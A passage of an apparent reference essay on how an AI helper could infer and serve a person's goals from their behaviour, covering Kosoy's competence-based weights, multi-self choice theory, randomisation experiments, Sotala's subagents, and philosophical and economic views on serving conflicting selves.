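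Some candidates differ only on outcomes the person has never considered. Someone who has always worked days can say how they would feel about a year of nights, but their answer is partly a forecast, and they may be bad at forecasting their feelings. Chajewska and colleagues report that, according to practitioners, women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate outcomes involving such a child differently from women who don't. For night shifts, a trial week would probably teach the helper more than another question, as long as the person could go back to days afterwards. But a week can't show how a year of nights would affect their health, or whether they would get used to it.

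## Whether the spread shows a divided person

A question or a trial week helps only if the person has a settled goal to report or discover. The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 could be inferred from any of four quite different people.

| The person | What the weights measure | What a longer record does |
|---|---|---|
| Has one simple goal and pursues it clumsily | The probability that each candidate is the goal | One candidate gains nearly all the weight |
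| Has one composite goal, such as a balance of health and career, and pursues it well | How closely each simple goal imitates the composite one | The composite goal overtakes the simple ones, if it is on the list |
| Hasn't settled how much each goal matters | Which way the choices have leaned so far | The weights may keep shifting with circumstances |
| Contains several parties, each with its own goal | Roughly how often each party has had its way | A goal that describes who acts when overtakes the simple ones |

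### When a good compromise looks like poor competence

Suppose a person has eight free evenings and can spend each one running or working. On four of them, a run would add 3 points to their health and work would add 1 to their career. On the other four, a deadline is near, so work would add 3 to their career and a run would add 1 to their health. The person values the two kinds of point equally, so they run on the first four evenings and work on the rest. None of the other 255 patterns gives as high a total, so the person's competence score for "health plus career" is 8 bits.

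Their score for health alone is much lower. They collect 12 of a possible 16 health points, and 36 of the 256 patterns do at least as well, which gives 2.8 bits. Career also gets 2.8 bits. Although the person made the best choice every evening, a helper with only health and career on its list would give each a weight of one half, and might conclude that the person is bad at getting what they want or torn between two goals.

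The helper could correct itself by looking at the pattern of exceptions. This person skips only the runs that matter least, whereas someone pursuing health clumsily would miss some important ones too. Only one of the 70 ways to pick four evenings out of eight matches what the person did. Schedule C is a similar case on a larger scale, since it is the best schedule under the weighted average of the three candidates but not under any one of them.

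The weights measure the helper's confidence in each candidate, not how the person trades one goal against another. Health leads career by one bit for the middling person. If every year adds another bit to the lead, after ten years health outweighs career by about 1,000 to 1. That ratio is right if the person has one simple goal. But if they care about both, and slightly more about health, the helper becomes nearly certain that they care only about health, and stops helping with their career even though it matters to them as much as ever.

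### How long the record has to be

Adding composite goals to the list fixes this, but they take longer to describe, so they get less weight when the record is short. The following figures are this reference's calculation, not Kosoy's. Suppose "health" takes 10 bits to describe and a person scores 4 bits on it over one period, such as a month. "Health on weekdays, career at weekends" takes 23 bits to describe, but the person scores 10 bits on it. The table shows g − K, the exponent in Kosoy's weights.

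| Independent stretches | Health alone | Health on weekdays, career at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 10 − 23 = −13 |
| 2 | at most 8 − 10 = −2 | 20 − 23 = −3 |
| 3 | at most 12 − 10 = 2 | 30 − 23 = 7 |

After one stretch, health has 128 times the weight of the composite goal, but after three, the composite goal has at least 32 times the weight of health. The description length counts only once, while the competence score grows with every stretch.

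The figures for health are upper limits because a baseline policy can do worse than the person in one stretch and make up for it by doing better in another. Someone who runs on three evenings out of four scores 1.7 bits, but three such weeks together score only 3.8 bits, not 5.0. The composite goal's score triples exactly if the person did as well as possible in every stretch, because a baseline policy then has no stretch in which it can do better.

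If each stretch allows 1,024 equally likely patterns, three stretches allow about a billion, and the chance level for that many is 4.4 bits. The composite goal is above this level and health is below it. So with this much evidence, the helper has some reason to believe that the person has the composite goal, but would have had little reason to believe that the person's goal is health even if there were no rival goal.

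But the stretches have to be independent. If an employer fixed the same timetable for all three months, the second and third months add little evidence. The split between weekdays and weekends might also come from the person's circumstances rather than their goal, such as a gym that closes on Saturdays. A helper has to build such limits into the baseline policies, or it will count them as evidence of what the person wants.

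### Two parties behind one policy

Suppose two parties share the person. One cares only about health and controls the weekdays, and the other cares only about career and controls the weekends. Their combined policy is the same as that of a single agent with the composite goal. Kosoy's score depends on the policy and the utility function being tested, so it is 10 bits per stretch in both cases. The description length is also the same, so no record, however long, can distinguish the two accounts by their scores.

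Waste that no fixed weighting of the goals would justify is relatively strong evidence that a person is divided. Someone who gives up 3 points of health for 1 of career on Monday, and 3 points of career for 1 of health on Tuesday, ends up 2 points worse off on both. Monday's trade makes sense only if a point of career is worth at least three of health, and Tuesday's only if it is worth at most a third of one. The person with eight evenings never did this, because they always gave up 1 point to get 3. But mistakes cause waste too, and a goal with a timetable built in ("career on Mondays, health on Tuesdays") would justify these trades. The test therefore assumes that a point of health is worth the same on both days.

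Paying to bind oneself is harder to explain as a mistake. A forgetful person might pay for a reminder, but someone who gives a friend £50 to keep if they skip a run expects to remember the run and to want something else by then. Even this doesn't prove that the person contains two parties. In one economic model of self-control, a patient planner deals with a series of short-sighted selves, yet economists can work out the outcome by solving a single decision problem. A unified person who finds temptation tiring might also pay to avoid it.

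The most convincing sign of a divided person would be two parts that undo each other's work at some expense. Suppose the person cancels their evening meetings each Monday and pays a fee to restore them each Friday. If nothing has changed in between, and the person can predict the whole cycle, it is hard to find a sensible goal that the cycle serves.

### How little choices prove by themselves

A helper that may assume any number of parties within a person can explain any set of choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows what a person picks from every possible menu but not what the options are. The observer may use several rankings, as long as each choice is the highest-ranked option on its menu in at least one of them. A single ranking works only if removing options the person didn't pick never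 changes their choice.

N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options. If the person doesn't pick E from the full menu of five schedules, the four rankings can each put a different one of A, B, C and D first and E second. When the person picks A, B, C or D from a menu, the ranking with that schedule first explains the choice. When they pick E, at least one other schedule must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that starts with the missing schedule has E as its highest available option. Four selves can therefore explain the choices from all 26 menus of two or more schedules, even if the person drew lots.

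Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. So if two or three rankings cover a person's choices among many options, the person's behaviour has some structure, but it doesn't follow that the person contains two or three parties.

Examples from Kalai and colleagues show that the number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can greatly overstate how divided the person is. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine has one simple habit, but with 1,000 wines the observer needs ten rankings to explain it. Explaining someone who always picks the middle option on a scale takes more than 800. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the middle choices are better explained by a person balancing two opposed considerations every time. That describes a compromise between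 health and career quite well, but the method would attribute many separate rankings to the person making it.

A small difference in a rule can also change how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choices. Consider two people who would both describe themselves as switching between two goals, health and career. The first takes the healthiest option unless it would push their career below some minimum, in which case they take the best option for their career. Explaining these choices can take two rankings. The second takes the healthiest option as long as it meets a minimum standard of health, and otherwise the best one for their career. One ranking explains all of these choices. It puts the options that meet the health standard first, in order of health, and then the rest in order of career.

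A cautious person can also look divided. Under minimax regret, the choice from the five schedules was D, but it changed to C when the employer withdrew E. It would take two rankings to describe the choices of a person who followed that rule, even though they use a single method for all of them.

Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude because the quality of an explanation depends on more than the number of rankings. In a standard example, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Two rankings explain this convincingly because the rule for switching between them is short. Kosoy's weights have a similar effect, because they penalize the description length of the switching rule as well as that of the goals.

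A theory of how the selves reach a decision doesn't help much either. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a theory specifying exactly how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen count how often a person's choices break the rule about removing options, and find that the number of violations a theory is guaranteed to explain rises in proportion to the number of selves. Their 2008 working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that under an extra condition, at most five selves are generally needed per violation.

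Fifteen selves would then usually be enough to explain three violations. With only three selves, for health, career and family time, the theorem doesn't guarantee an explanation of even one violation, so a person's choices could disprove the three-self theory. A helper testing whether someone is divided should therefore fix the number of selves, and preferably their goals, before looking at the choices.

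### People who vary their choices on purpose

Experiments can reveal more than passive observation because researchers can repeat the same choice. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten choices between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, each choice came up several times, with other questions in between. In a later part, the students faced seven of the choices three times in a row, knowing in advance that the choices would repeat. The researchers paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so the students couldn't build a mixed portfolio by varying their answers.

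When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Their answers varied almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, one lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with equal probability and the other paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. Closeness in expected value didn't explain the pattern. Of the students who changed their answers when the repetitions came in a row, 79% said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

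The students could also pay one token to let a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Nobody who maximises expected utility would pay for this, because a coin flip never has higher expected utility than the better lottery.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while tracking how people moved the mouse towards their answer. 84% of participants varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart, and 65% did when they came in a row. Mouse paths tend to curve more when people hesitate. The paths stayed about equally curved across distant repetitions, but straightened sharply after the first of three repetitions in a row, as if people had planned all three answers at the start. Participants also made plain errors. With distant repetitions, 24% varied their answers even when one lottery was at least as good as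 the other in every respect, compared with 6% in the original experiment.

A helper that treats every departure from a person's usual choice as a mistake can override deliberate choices. Someone who runs on three evenings out of four may be mixing runs and evenings off on purpose, in which case a helper that gets them to run on the fourth evening takes away something they chose.

We can learn less from the experiments about whether such a person is divided. Suppose someone is choosing between A and B, and the only candidate utility functions are health and career. If they weight the two equally and average them, A, B and a coin flip between them all score 0.5, so the flip isn't worth paying for. If they judge each option by its lowest expected utility under either candidate, A and B score 0 and the flip scores 0.5. Two parties striking a Nash bargain, with gains measured from their worst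 scores, would also choose the flip, because the product of their gains is 0.25 for the flip and 0 for A or B. Willingness to pay for the flip could therefore come from either a cautious person with unsettled preferences or a pair of bargaining parties.

Agranov and Ortoleva favour the cautious account of their results, in which a person has several utility functions in mind and hedges between them. They note that their design can't rule out that a person's utility function changes at random between consecutive questions. In a later survey (2022), they report that people randomise in choices about time, other people and games as well as lotteries, and that those who randomise in one area tend to do so in others. They relate this to incomplete preferences, which fits a person who hasn't settled how much each goal matters. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people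 mix between a fixed option and one that gradually improved. Most people mixed in most of the questions, and over a very large range of values. If this mixing reflects unsettled preferences, such preferences are common even in simple choices about small sums of money.

### One valuation system or two

Some researchers have looked for the division in the brain. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, scanned people while they chose between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. A group of areas that included the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when one of the vouchers was available the same day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active than the first group of areas when people chose the later voucher.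 The researchers proposed that an impatient system and a more patient one compete to determine the choice.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, challenged the idea that the supposedly impatient brain areas respond mainly to immediate rewards. They offered people a fixed sum immediately or a larger one after a delay of up to six months, and used each person's choices to work out how much the delayed sums were worth to them. Activity in those areas closely followed the person's own valuations, in patient and impatient people alike. If the areas responded mainly to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the valuations did.

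Kable and Glimcher's result seems more informative because they compared brain activity with each person's measured preferences. It suggests that the brain brings immediate and delayed rewards onto one scale before choosing, as it would in a person with a composite goal. But several competing processes could still contribute to that scale. Even two separate systems wouldn't amount to two parties with their own goals, since both might help work out what best serves the same goal. A helper can't tell from either experiment whether a person who cancels their runs is divided.

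### Models in which the goal switches

Recent work on animals drops the assumption that one reward function explains the whole record of an animal's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a long record into stretches, each with its own reward function, and lets the switches depend on what the animal has done before. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate from the history which reward function is active at each step.

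The method combines this estimate with how well each reward function explains the next move. Suppose the network gives equal probabilities to a mouse looking for water and going home, and the mouse's next move has a probability of 0.8 if it wants water and 0.2 if it wants to go home. The probability that it wants water is then 0.8. The method assigns every move this way, refits the reward functions and the network to the assigned moves, and repeats.

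The test data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours in the dark. A port gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. When set to infer three reward functions, the method found one for seeking water, one for returning to the entrance and one for exploring. In predicting moves it hadn't trained on, it scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. Scores closer to zero are better.

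Adding more reward functions kept improving the predictions, though the gains levelled off from four. Sheng and colleagues then applied the method to recordings of people steering a robot arm, where the score rose from −1.81 with two reward functions to −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. But beyond four, the stretches became very short, and the new "goals" were only small adjustments of the gripper. A helper therefore can't determine how many goals someone has from better prediction alone.

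With four reward functions, the method labelled the stretches as approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. For a person moving a cup, these are steps towards one goal and don't suggest a divided person. The mice may be similar, since an animal that drinks, goes home and looks around may be serving a single interest in staying alive as its needs change. In one of the simulations, the reward functions switched because of a single agent's rule, which made it 15 percentage points more likely to give up on its target each time it hit a barrier, up to 90%.

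Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, distinguish switching between objectives from gradual change in them. They found that mice catching crickets moved among a small set of objectives within a single trial, while the rewards of mice in a labyrinth changed slowly as they learned it. In people, slow change might mean that a preference was still forming, or that experience had shown them what they liked.

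Motivation can also change while goals stay the same. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* describes monkeys that went through long streaks of accepting or rejecting chances of a reward. A model with two states of general willingness fitted their choices better than the alternatives. Someone who stops running in November may care about their health as much as in June but be less willing to make an effort for anything.

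None of these studies tested for signs of separate parties, such as an animal accepting a loss to undo what it did an hour earlier. Their models are still useful to a helper, because they can show when a person's behaviour changes and what tends to come before the change.

### Kosoy's reply, and people who defeat themselves

Kosoy suggests that the parts of a person might act as one agent through superrationality, in which each part cooperates because it expects the others to reason the same way. If the parts cooperate like this, a helper can treat the person as having one composite goal.

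Suppose going to bed early makes a person 6 points worse off that evening and 10 points better off over the following days. In the evening, they count the later benefit at half its value, so going to bed early is worth −6 + 5 = −1, and they stay up. But when they think about any future evening, they halve both numbers, so going to bed early is worth −3 + 5 = 2. If tonight's decision also settled just one later evening, going to bed early would be worth −1 + 2 = 1. Superrational selves would treat their decisions as linked in this way and all go to bed early.

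Someone who stays up every night and regrets it every morning hasn't managed this. Kosoy attributes other irrational behaviour to limited attention or noise, but that explanation doesn't fit someone who watches the clock and stays up anyway.

One way to test this, using the same numbers, is to offer the person a screen lock at ten in the evening that starts at once and lasts for seven nights. Even in their impatient mood, the lock is worth −1 + 6 × 2 = 11 to them, so they should accept. Impatience alone does not explain why someone would ask for the lock every morning and refuse it every night. Such a person seems to want different things at different times of day and not to have settled on a compromise.

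Even parts that cooperate might not behave like an agent with an ordinary utility function. As with A and B, parts that struck a Nash bargain could prefer a coin flip between two options to either option. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts Nash bargaining as a useful departure from ordinary expected utility, and says that it can be rewritten in expected-utility form as a kind of game against an opponent. So Kosoy's theory might be able to describe a person whose parts bargain, but the helper would need that larger theory and couldn't just look for the right weighting of health and career.

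Kosoy also argues, without relying on cooperation, that when we ask whether an AI is good for someone, we already assume that the person has more or less well-defined values, even if this is only an approximation. She compares this to the Sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly defined because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The concept still works well for many purposes in astronomy.

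The comparison is a good one, but it also shows where the approximation fails. The Sun's centre of mass is useful for calculating a planet's orbit, but not for understanding how hot gas moves inside the Sun. Similarly, a single goal may be accurate enough for a helper choosing a doctor or a flat, where the parts of a person want much the same thing. But whether to enforce a bedtime is a question about how those parts relate to one another. Asking what is good for someone doesn't require them to have only one goal, since we can also ask what would be good for each of several parties.

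### Sotala's multi-agent picture

Kosoy names Kaj Sotala as someone who thinks that people consist of several agents. Sotala set out this view in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays begun in 2019. He draws on neuroscience and on Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats a person's conflicting impulses as parts with their own purposes. His subagents are more like specialised routines than little people. They have learned from experience, watch for particular situations and compete to influence what the person does.

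One of his examples is a robot that has to survive in a dangerous world. It might need routines that steer it away from anything resembling a past disaster, and others that take over in an emergency. Routines that were useful when the robot acquired them could become harmful after its circumstances changed. Similarly, a person whose first manager humiliated them over a missed deadline might still, twenty years later and in a much kinder office, cancel every run at the first sign that a project will be late.

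This picture explains some things that a single goal pursued clumsily doesn't. Random mistakes should be scattered across the week, but this person cancels runs after emails from their manager. Good arguments for running have no effect, because the routine that cancels the runs doesn't involve weighing health against career. The picture also suggests that the conflict could fade if the person learned that missed deadlines no longer lead to humiliation. If so, the routine depended on a mistaken belief, and the person may have been less divided than they looked.

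Much of the support for this comes from therapy and from people's reports about their own minds, which can't show that the parts are separate agents. Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives another reason for caution, since anyone who may add a new part for each puzzling choice can explain every choice. Sotala's picture is most useful when the helper specifies a few parts and their triggers in advance. The helper could then check whether the person cancels more runs after an email from the manager than after an equally urgent one from a friend, and calculate separate competence scores for the evenings that follow the manager's emails. If "avoid criticism" scores highly on those evenings and health scores highly on the others, the helper has found a pattern that the single set of weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 hid. To find out whether the two are rivals or steps in one plan, the helper would still have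 to check whether either gives something up to undo what the other has done.

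## Serving a person whose goals really conflict

Suppose the helper has confirmed that health, career and family time are each the goal of a different part of the person. The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 can no longer be the chances that each goal is the true one, because the person has all three.

If the person has a single goal and the helper doesn't know which, schedule A is a bet. It has a 4/7 chance of giving the person everything they want and a 3/7 chance of giving them a wasted year. If the person is divided, A is certain to give one part everything and the other two nothing. The average is 0.57 in both cases. A sensible person might take the bet, but the certain loss to the career and family parts is harder to justify.

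The opposite mistake is to treat a single-minded person as divided. C serves all three goals, with 0.7 for health, 0.6 for career and 0.2 for family time. If the person only ever wanted health, a helper that chooses C gives up 0.3 to serve two goals the person doesn't have. C is a sensible hedge until the helper learns which goal the person has. If a year's observation shows that the goal is health, the helper should switch to A, because keeping to C out of fairness loses another 0.3 every year. If the goal turns out to be family time, keeping to C loses 0.8 a year.

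Asking the person which goal they hold also works differently when their goals really conflict. When the person had a single true goal, learning it was worth up to 0.40 to the helper. A divided person might sincerely answer "health" at breakfast and "career" in the evening, and a helper that acts on either answer serves only that goal.

### Weights as claims

A helper that accepts that a person's goals really conflict still has to decide how much weight to give each one. It could use the probabilities it has already assigned to the candidate utility functions, but Kosoy proposed them as estimates of what the person is pursuing, not of how much each goal should count.

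Suppose someone watches television on nine of their ten free evenings and spends the other on a novel they have wanted to finish for years. Of the 1,024 ways to divide the evenings between the two, 11 include at least nine evenings of television, while 1,023 include at least one evening of writing. If the two goals take equally long to describe, television therefore gets 93 times as much weight as the novel. A good novel probably takes longer to describe than an evening of television, which would widen the gap. These weights are a reasonable guess about what drives the person's evenings, but using them to divide the person's time would give the novel about 1% because the person has been bad at writing it, which may be why they wanted a helper.

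The weights also depend on things that shouldn't affect how strong a claim each part of the person has. Another year of similar behaviour can double the ratio between two candidates, though watching for longer doesn't make a part twice as important. Choosing a different programming language can put career ahead of health. A part may also score badly because somebody else kept the person from acting on it, such as an employer who schedules every meeting at the children's bedtime.

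There is still a serious case for relying on behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices can guide welfare judgements simply because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying objective. Analysts who look behind choices for a person's "true" utility end up making paternalistic judgements or relying on another measure of wellbeing, which may not be feasible. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* similarly objects to assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. Saying you want to write a novel is easy, and some people who say it would be miserable if a helper held them to it. A helper that discounts behaviour also has more room to favour whichever part of the person it approves of.

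This supports paying attention to what people do, but it doesn't support the 93 to 1 ratio. Bernheim and Rangel follow choices where the choices agree and accept that there is no answer where the choices conflict, rather than weighing one part against another.

### Siding with what the person endorses

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt suggested a different way to tell a habit from an aim. People have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move you to act a second-order volition. By the definitions in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a person must have second-order volitions, whereas a "wanton" has none and doesn't care which desire they act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and wants the desire not to take it to prevail.

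A helper that accepts this view sides with the desire the person endorses, however rarely they act on it. If the television viewer wishes they would act on their urge to write, the helper treats the novel as the goal and television as an obstacle. The premise is that the endorsed desire belongs to the person in a way the other doesn't.

But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and it needs some authority that the first-order desires lack. If that authority comes from a third-order desire, then the third-order desire needs a source of authority too. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds "self-imposed dilemmas" in Frankfurt's essay. Endorsement can also have a bad source. Someone may approve of their ambition only because their father would have approved of it, and be ashamed of wanting to rest.

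The view helps most when one of the competing desires is an addiction or a habit. It helps much less with choosing among the five schedules, because most people would endorse caring about their health, their career and their family. The person may even endorse ambition on Monday and fatherhood on Saturday, in which case their endorsements conflict too. The view gives the helper no guidance for serving a wanton, who endorses none of their desires.

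### Siding with the self that plans ahead

The central case in Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) is a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them to stop, but hardly anyone thinks they should have let him go.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished such cases from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who expects to want a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television. Someone at odds with their later self pays extra for a room without one because they expect to want the film. The first person plans for all their moods, like a parent dividing treats among children. In the second person, no single self plans for the rest. Different selves take turns in command, and some of them care a great deal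 about what the others do.

The usual reason for siding with the planner is that the other self is temporarily impaired by sleep, drink, rage or panic. There is also the argument of the philosopher Jon Elster, whom Schelling cites, that the planner is the authentic self because it typically makes plans to restrain the other self, which thinks only about the present episode.

Schelling isn't satisfied with either reason. The self that sets the alarm may judge the discomfort of getting up accurately, but it isn't the one in bed, and people write about these questions only when they are awake. Ahab's thanks afterwards wouldn't settle the matter, because he would no longer be in pain when he gave them. Schelling concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of agony is worse than death, just as he couldn't if one person suffered the pain and another was saved by it. He sides with the Ahab who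 wants to live, but describes this as taking sides rather than as the result of a calculation.

The planner can also be less sensible than the self who has to live with the plan. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls going to bed as a boy with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for Antarctica. He made the decision every evening while he was warm, then woke up cold in the night and cursed his earlier self. People who starve themselves out of vanity and then give in to a good meal with friends are a similar case.

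American law, as Schelling describes it, gives the planner little help. A guest at a weight-loss farm can't authorise the staff to keep them there after they ask to leave, because nobody can make a binding contract with themselves. The law does offer delay, such as issuing marriage licences only during the day. Delay stops a self that is in charge for an hour from acting, without declaring it the wrong self. A helper could do the same by holding a request to cancel a run or an angry resignation letter for a short time and then asking again. Delay doesn't help with a conflict between schedules B and E, since both are plans for a whole year rather than impulses.

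### Bargains between successive selves

If no self has a stronger claim than the others, perhaps they should reach an agreement. The psychiatrist George Ainslie takes this approach, in work that Schelling called the richest he had found on the subject. In Ainslie's account, a person's successive selves are in something like a repeated negotiation, and a personal rule such as "never cancel a run" is the agreement that prevents conflict between them.

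*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) presents an economic model of how such a rule could hold without anyone to enforce it. People remember their past motives poorly, so they judge their willpower by what they did, and a lapse sets a precedent that weakens later restraint. In the earlier bedtime example, going to bed early tonight was worth −1 to the evening self, while each future early night was worth 2. Suppose a lapse tonight would lower the probability of each of the next six early nights by p. The expected loss is 6 × 2 × p, and the gain from staying up tonight is 1, so the evening self keeps the rule if p is more than 1/12, or about 8%.

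A well-meaning helper can therefore do harm by locking the screens on the next six nights whatever happens tonight, because p then falls to zero and the evening self has no reason to keep the rule. A helper meant to support the bargain should leave intact the person's own record of keeping it, and perhaps make that record easier to see.

The main difficulty with the bargaining view is that the competing selves never meet. Schelling notes that they have no mediator and no agreed way of weighting their preferences, so he expects them to use tactics against each other, such as keeping no alcohol in the house. But he also imagines each self hiring an attorney, and the attorneys having the power to reach and enforce a bargain. A helper could represent several selves at once, though it would have to avoid favoring whichever one talks to it most.

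In Nash bargaining, a divided person has a natural disagreement point, which mere candidates lacked. If the parts fail to agree, the person goes on living as they do now. If that means last year's schedule, which scores 0.3 for every part, the family part would refuse C. D is the only one of the five options that leaves no part worse off than last year, and it wins whatever weights the parts have. But this disagreement point isn't necessarily fair. If one part has bullied the others for years, bargaining from the present rewards it for that.

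### Acting only where every part agrees

A helper could also decline to trade one part off against another, and make only changes that every part favours. This drops completeness, the standard assumption that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what is left of expected utility without it. They keep transitivity, along with two other axioms. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change that. Continuity requires comparisons to survive when the lotteries approach a limit. A preference over lotteries meets these conditions exactly when there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

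p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in 𝒰

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. (The proof needs a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite list meets.) One option is strictly better than another if every utility function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. In the variant of Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, every function has to rank a strictly preferred option higher.

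This method doesn't use the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Every comparison stays the same if we double the health numbers, add a constant to them, or add to the set any weighted average of the functions already in it. Dubra and colleagues mention indecisive individuals and decision makers made up of several agents as reasons to study such preferences, so the same mathematics describes someone who hasn't made up their mind and someone whose goals conflict.

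Each of the five schedules beats every other on at least one goal, so none of the ten pairs has a winner. No single schedule is unanimously better than D, although the lottery between C and E is. The helper can still recommend D over last year's schedule, but not C.

A person can lack a preference between two schedules without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent between A and C, a small improvement to C should make them prefer C. Suppose C offered slightly better sleep, work and dinners, and scored 0.72, 0.62 and 0.22. It would be better than the old C but still not better than A, which scores 1 on health. A helper that mistook the person's hesitation for indifference would wrongly expect any small improvement to decide the choice.

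Dubra and colleagues also prove there is always a single utility function that respects every preference the person has. One example is a weighted average of health, career and family time, with all weights positive. Maximising it leads to an option that no other option unanimously beats. But the average ranks every pair of options, and nobody can tell from it which rankings came from the person and which the helper made up.

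### When the choices themselves conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's version of this rule needs no utility functions or theory of selves. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The helper follows such choices and leaves the rest undecided.

Suppose that in the morning the person chooses a run over an evening's work, but in the evening chooses the work over the run. Neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. One analyst might discard the evening choice as a lapse of self-control, and another the morning choice because people overthink things from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel, who consider a reversal of this kind, keep both choices and accept the ambiguity, because choices alone can't show which analyst is right. But if the person never chooses to drift around the internet at the office when they could run or work, then running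 and working are both unambiguously better than drifting, and the helper can safely eliminate the drifting.

The relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose X were unambiguously chosen over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Offered all three, the person has to choose one, but they never choose Y when X is available, Z when Y is available, or X when Z is available. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

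A person's choices can settle cases that unanimity among their goals can't. If someone takes C whenever it is available, C is unambiguously chosen over A, even though health alone would favour A. Bernheim and Rangel make a related objection to judging welfare by unanimity among a person's conflicting preferences. They point out that this generally fails to match ordinary welfare economics, even when the person's choices are perfectly consistent. A helper that has correctly identified three goals could still ignore a compromise the person reached among them long ago.

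However, if the person even once browsed the internet after a terrible day when they could have gone running, the relation no longer ranks the two. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but ask for objective grounds. Excluding every choice made when tired would in effect go back to favoring the planning self.

### Choosing without a ranking, and the risk of exploitation

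The person needs a schedule for the year even if there is no way to rank the five. In *Hard Choices*, Isaac Levi (1986) argues that a single ranking need not always underlie someone's conflicting values. People often have to choose before they have balanced those values, and a rational choice then only needs to be "admissible", not optimal.

More exactly, an option can be called admissible if it is best under some weighting of the conflicting goals. A, B, C and E all pass. D fails because, under every weighting, C or E has a higher weighted average. This test is stricter than the last one, and it rejects D even though D is the only schedule that is no worse than last year's on any goal. Someone who wants D therefore has to think that avoiding a loss on any goal matters in itself.

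If the person picks B from the admissible schedules, that doesn't show that they rank career first. A helper that updates its weights by treating the choice as evidence of a goal would gradually attribute to the person a ranking they don't have.

Critics worry that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a person has schedule A, and a trader offers schedule C in exchange. Neither is better than the other, so the person accepts. The trader then offers A back for a fee that lowers its score by 0.05 under all three utility functions. A with the fee still beats C on health, so the person may accept again. They would then have the schedule they started with, minus the fee, which is worse under every utility function.

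*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses an argument of this kind, which Gustafsson uses to defend completeness, and a reply by Elliott Thornley. Thornley replies that the person can avoid the trap by refusing any offer worse than something they turned down earlier. They gave up A, so they refuse A with the fee. A later paper by Petersen formalises such a rule and proves that it protects agents with incomplete preferences.

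Under this rule, the options a person can accept depend on their past choices. Someone who had C all along could accept A with the fee, while someone who swapped A for C couldn't, though both face the same choice from now on. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that excludes this kind of dependence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies seriously challenge that principle. Letting the past matter seems a small drawback if it keeps the person from being cheated. A divided person has a harder problem, because the self who accepts the second offer may not care what an earlier self turned down. A helper with a reliable memory could protect them from such trades without deciding which part is right.

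### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a helper shouldn't start by searching for the right preferences, because people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as health or loyalty, then tries to balance those judgements before deciding. This balancing is often easy for groceries or travel, where a helper can reasonably use a single score. It may fail when someone is choosing a career or a country to live in.

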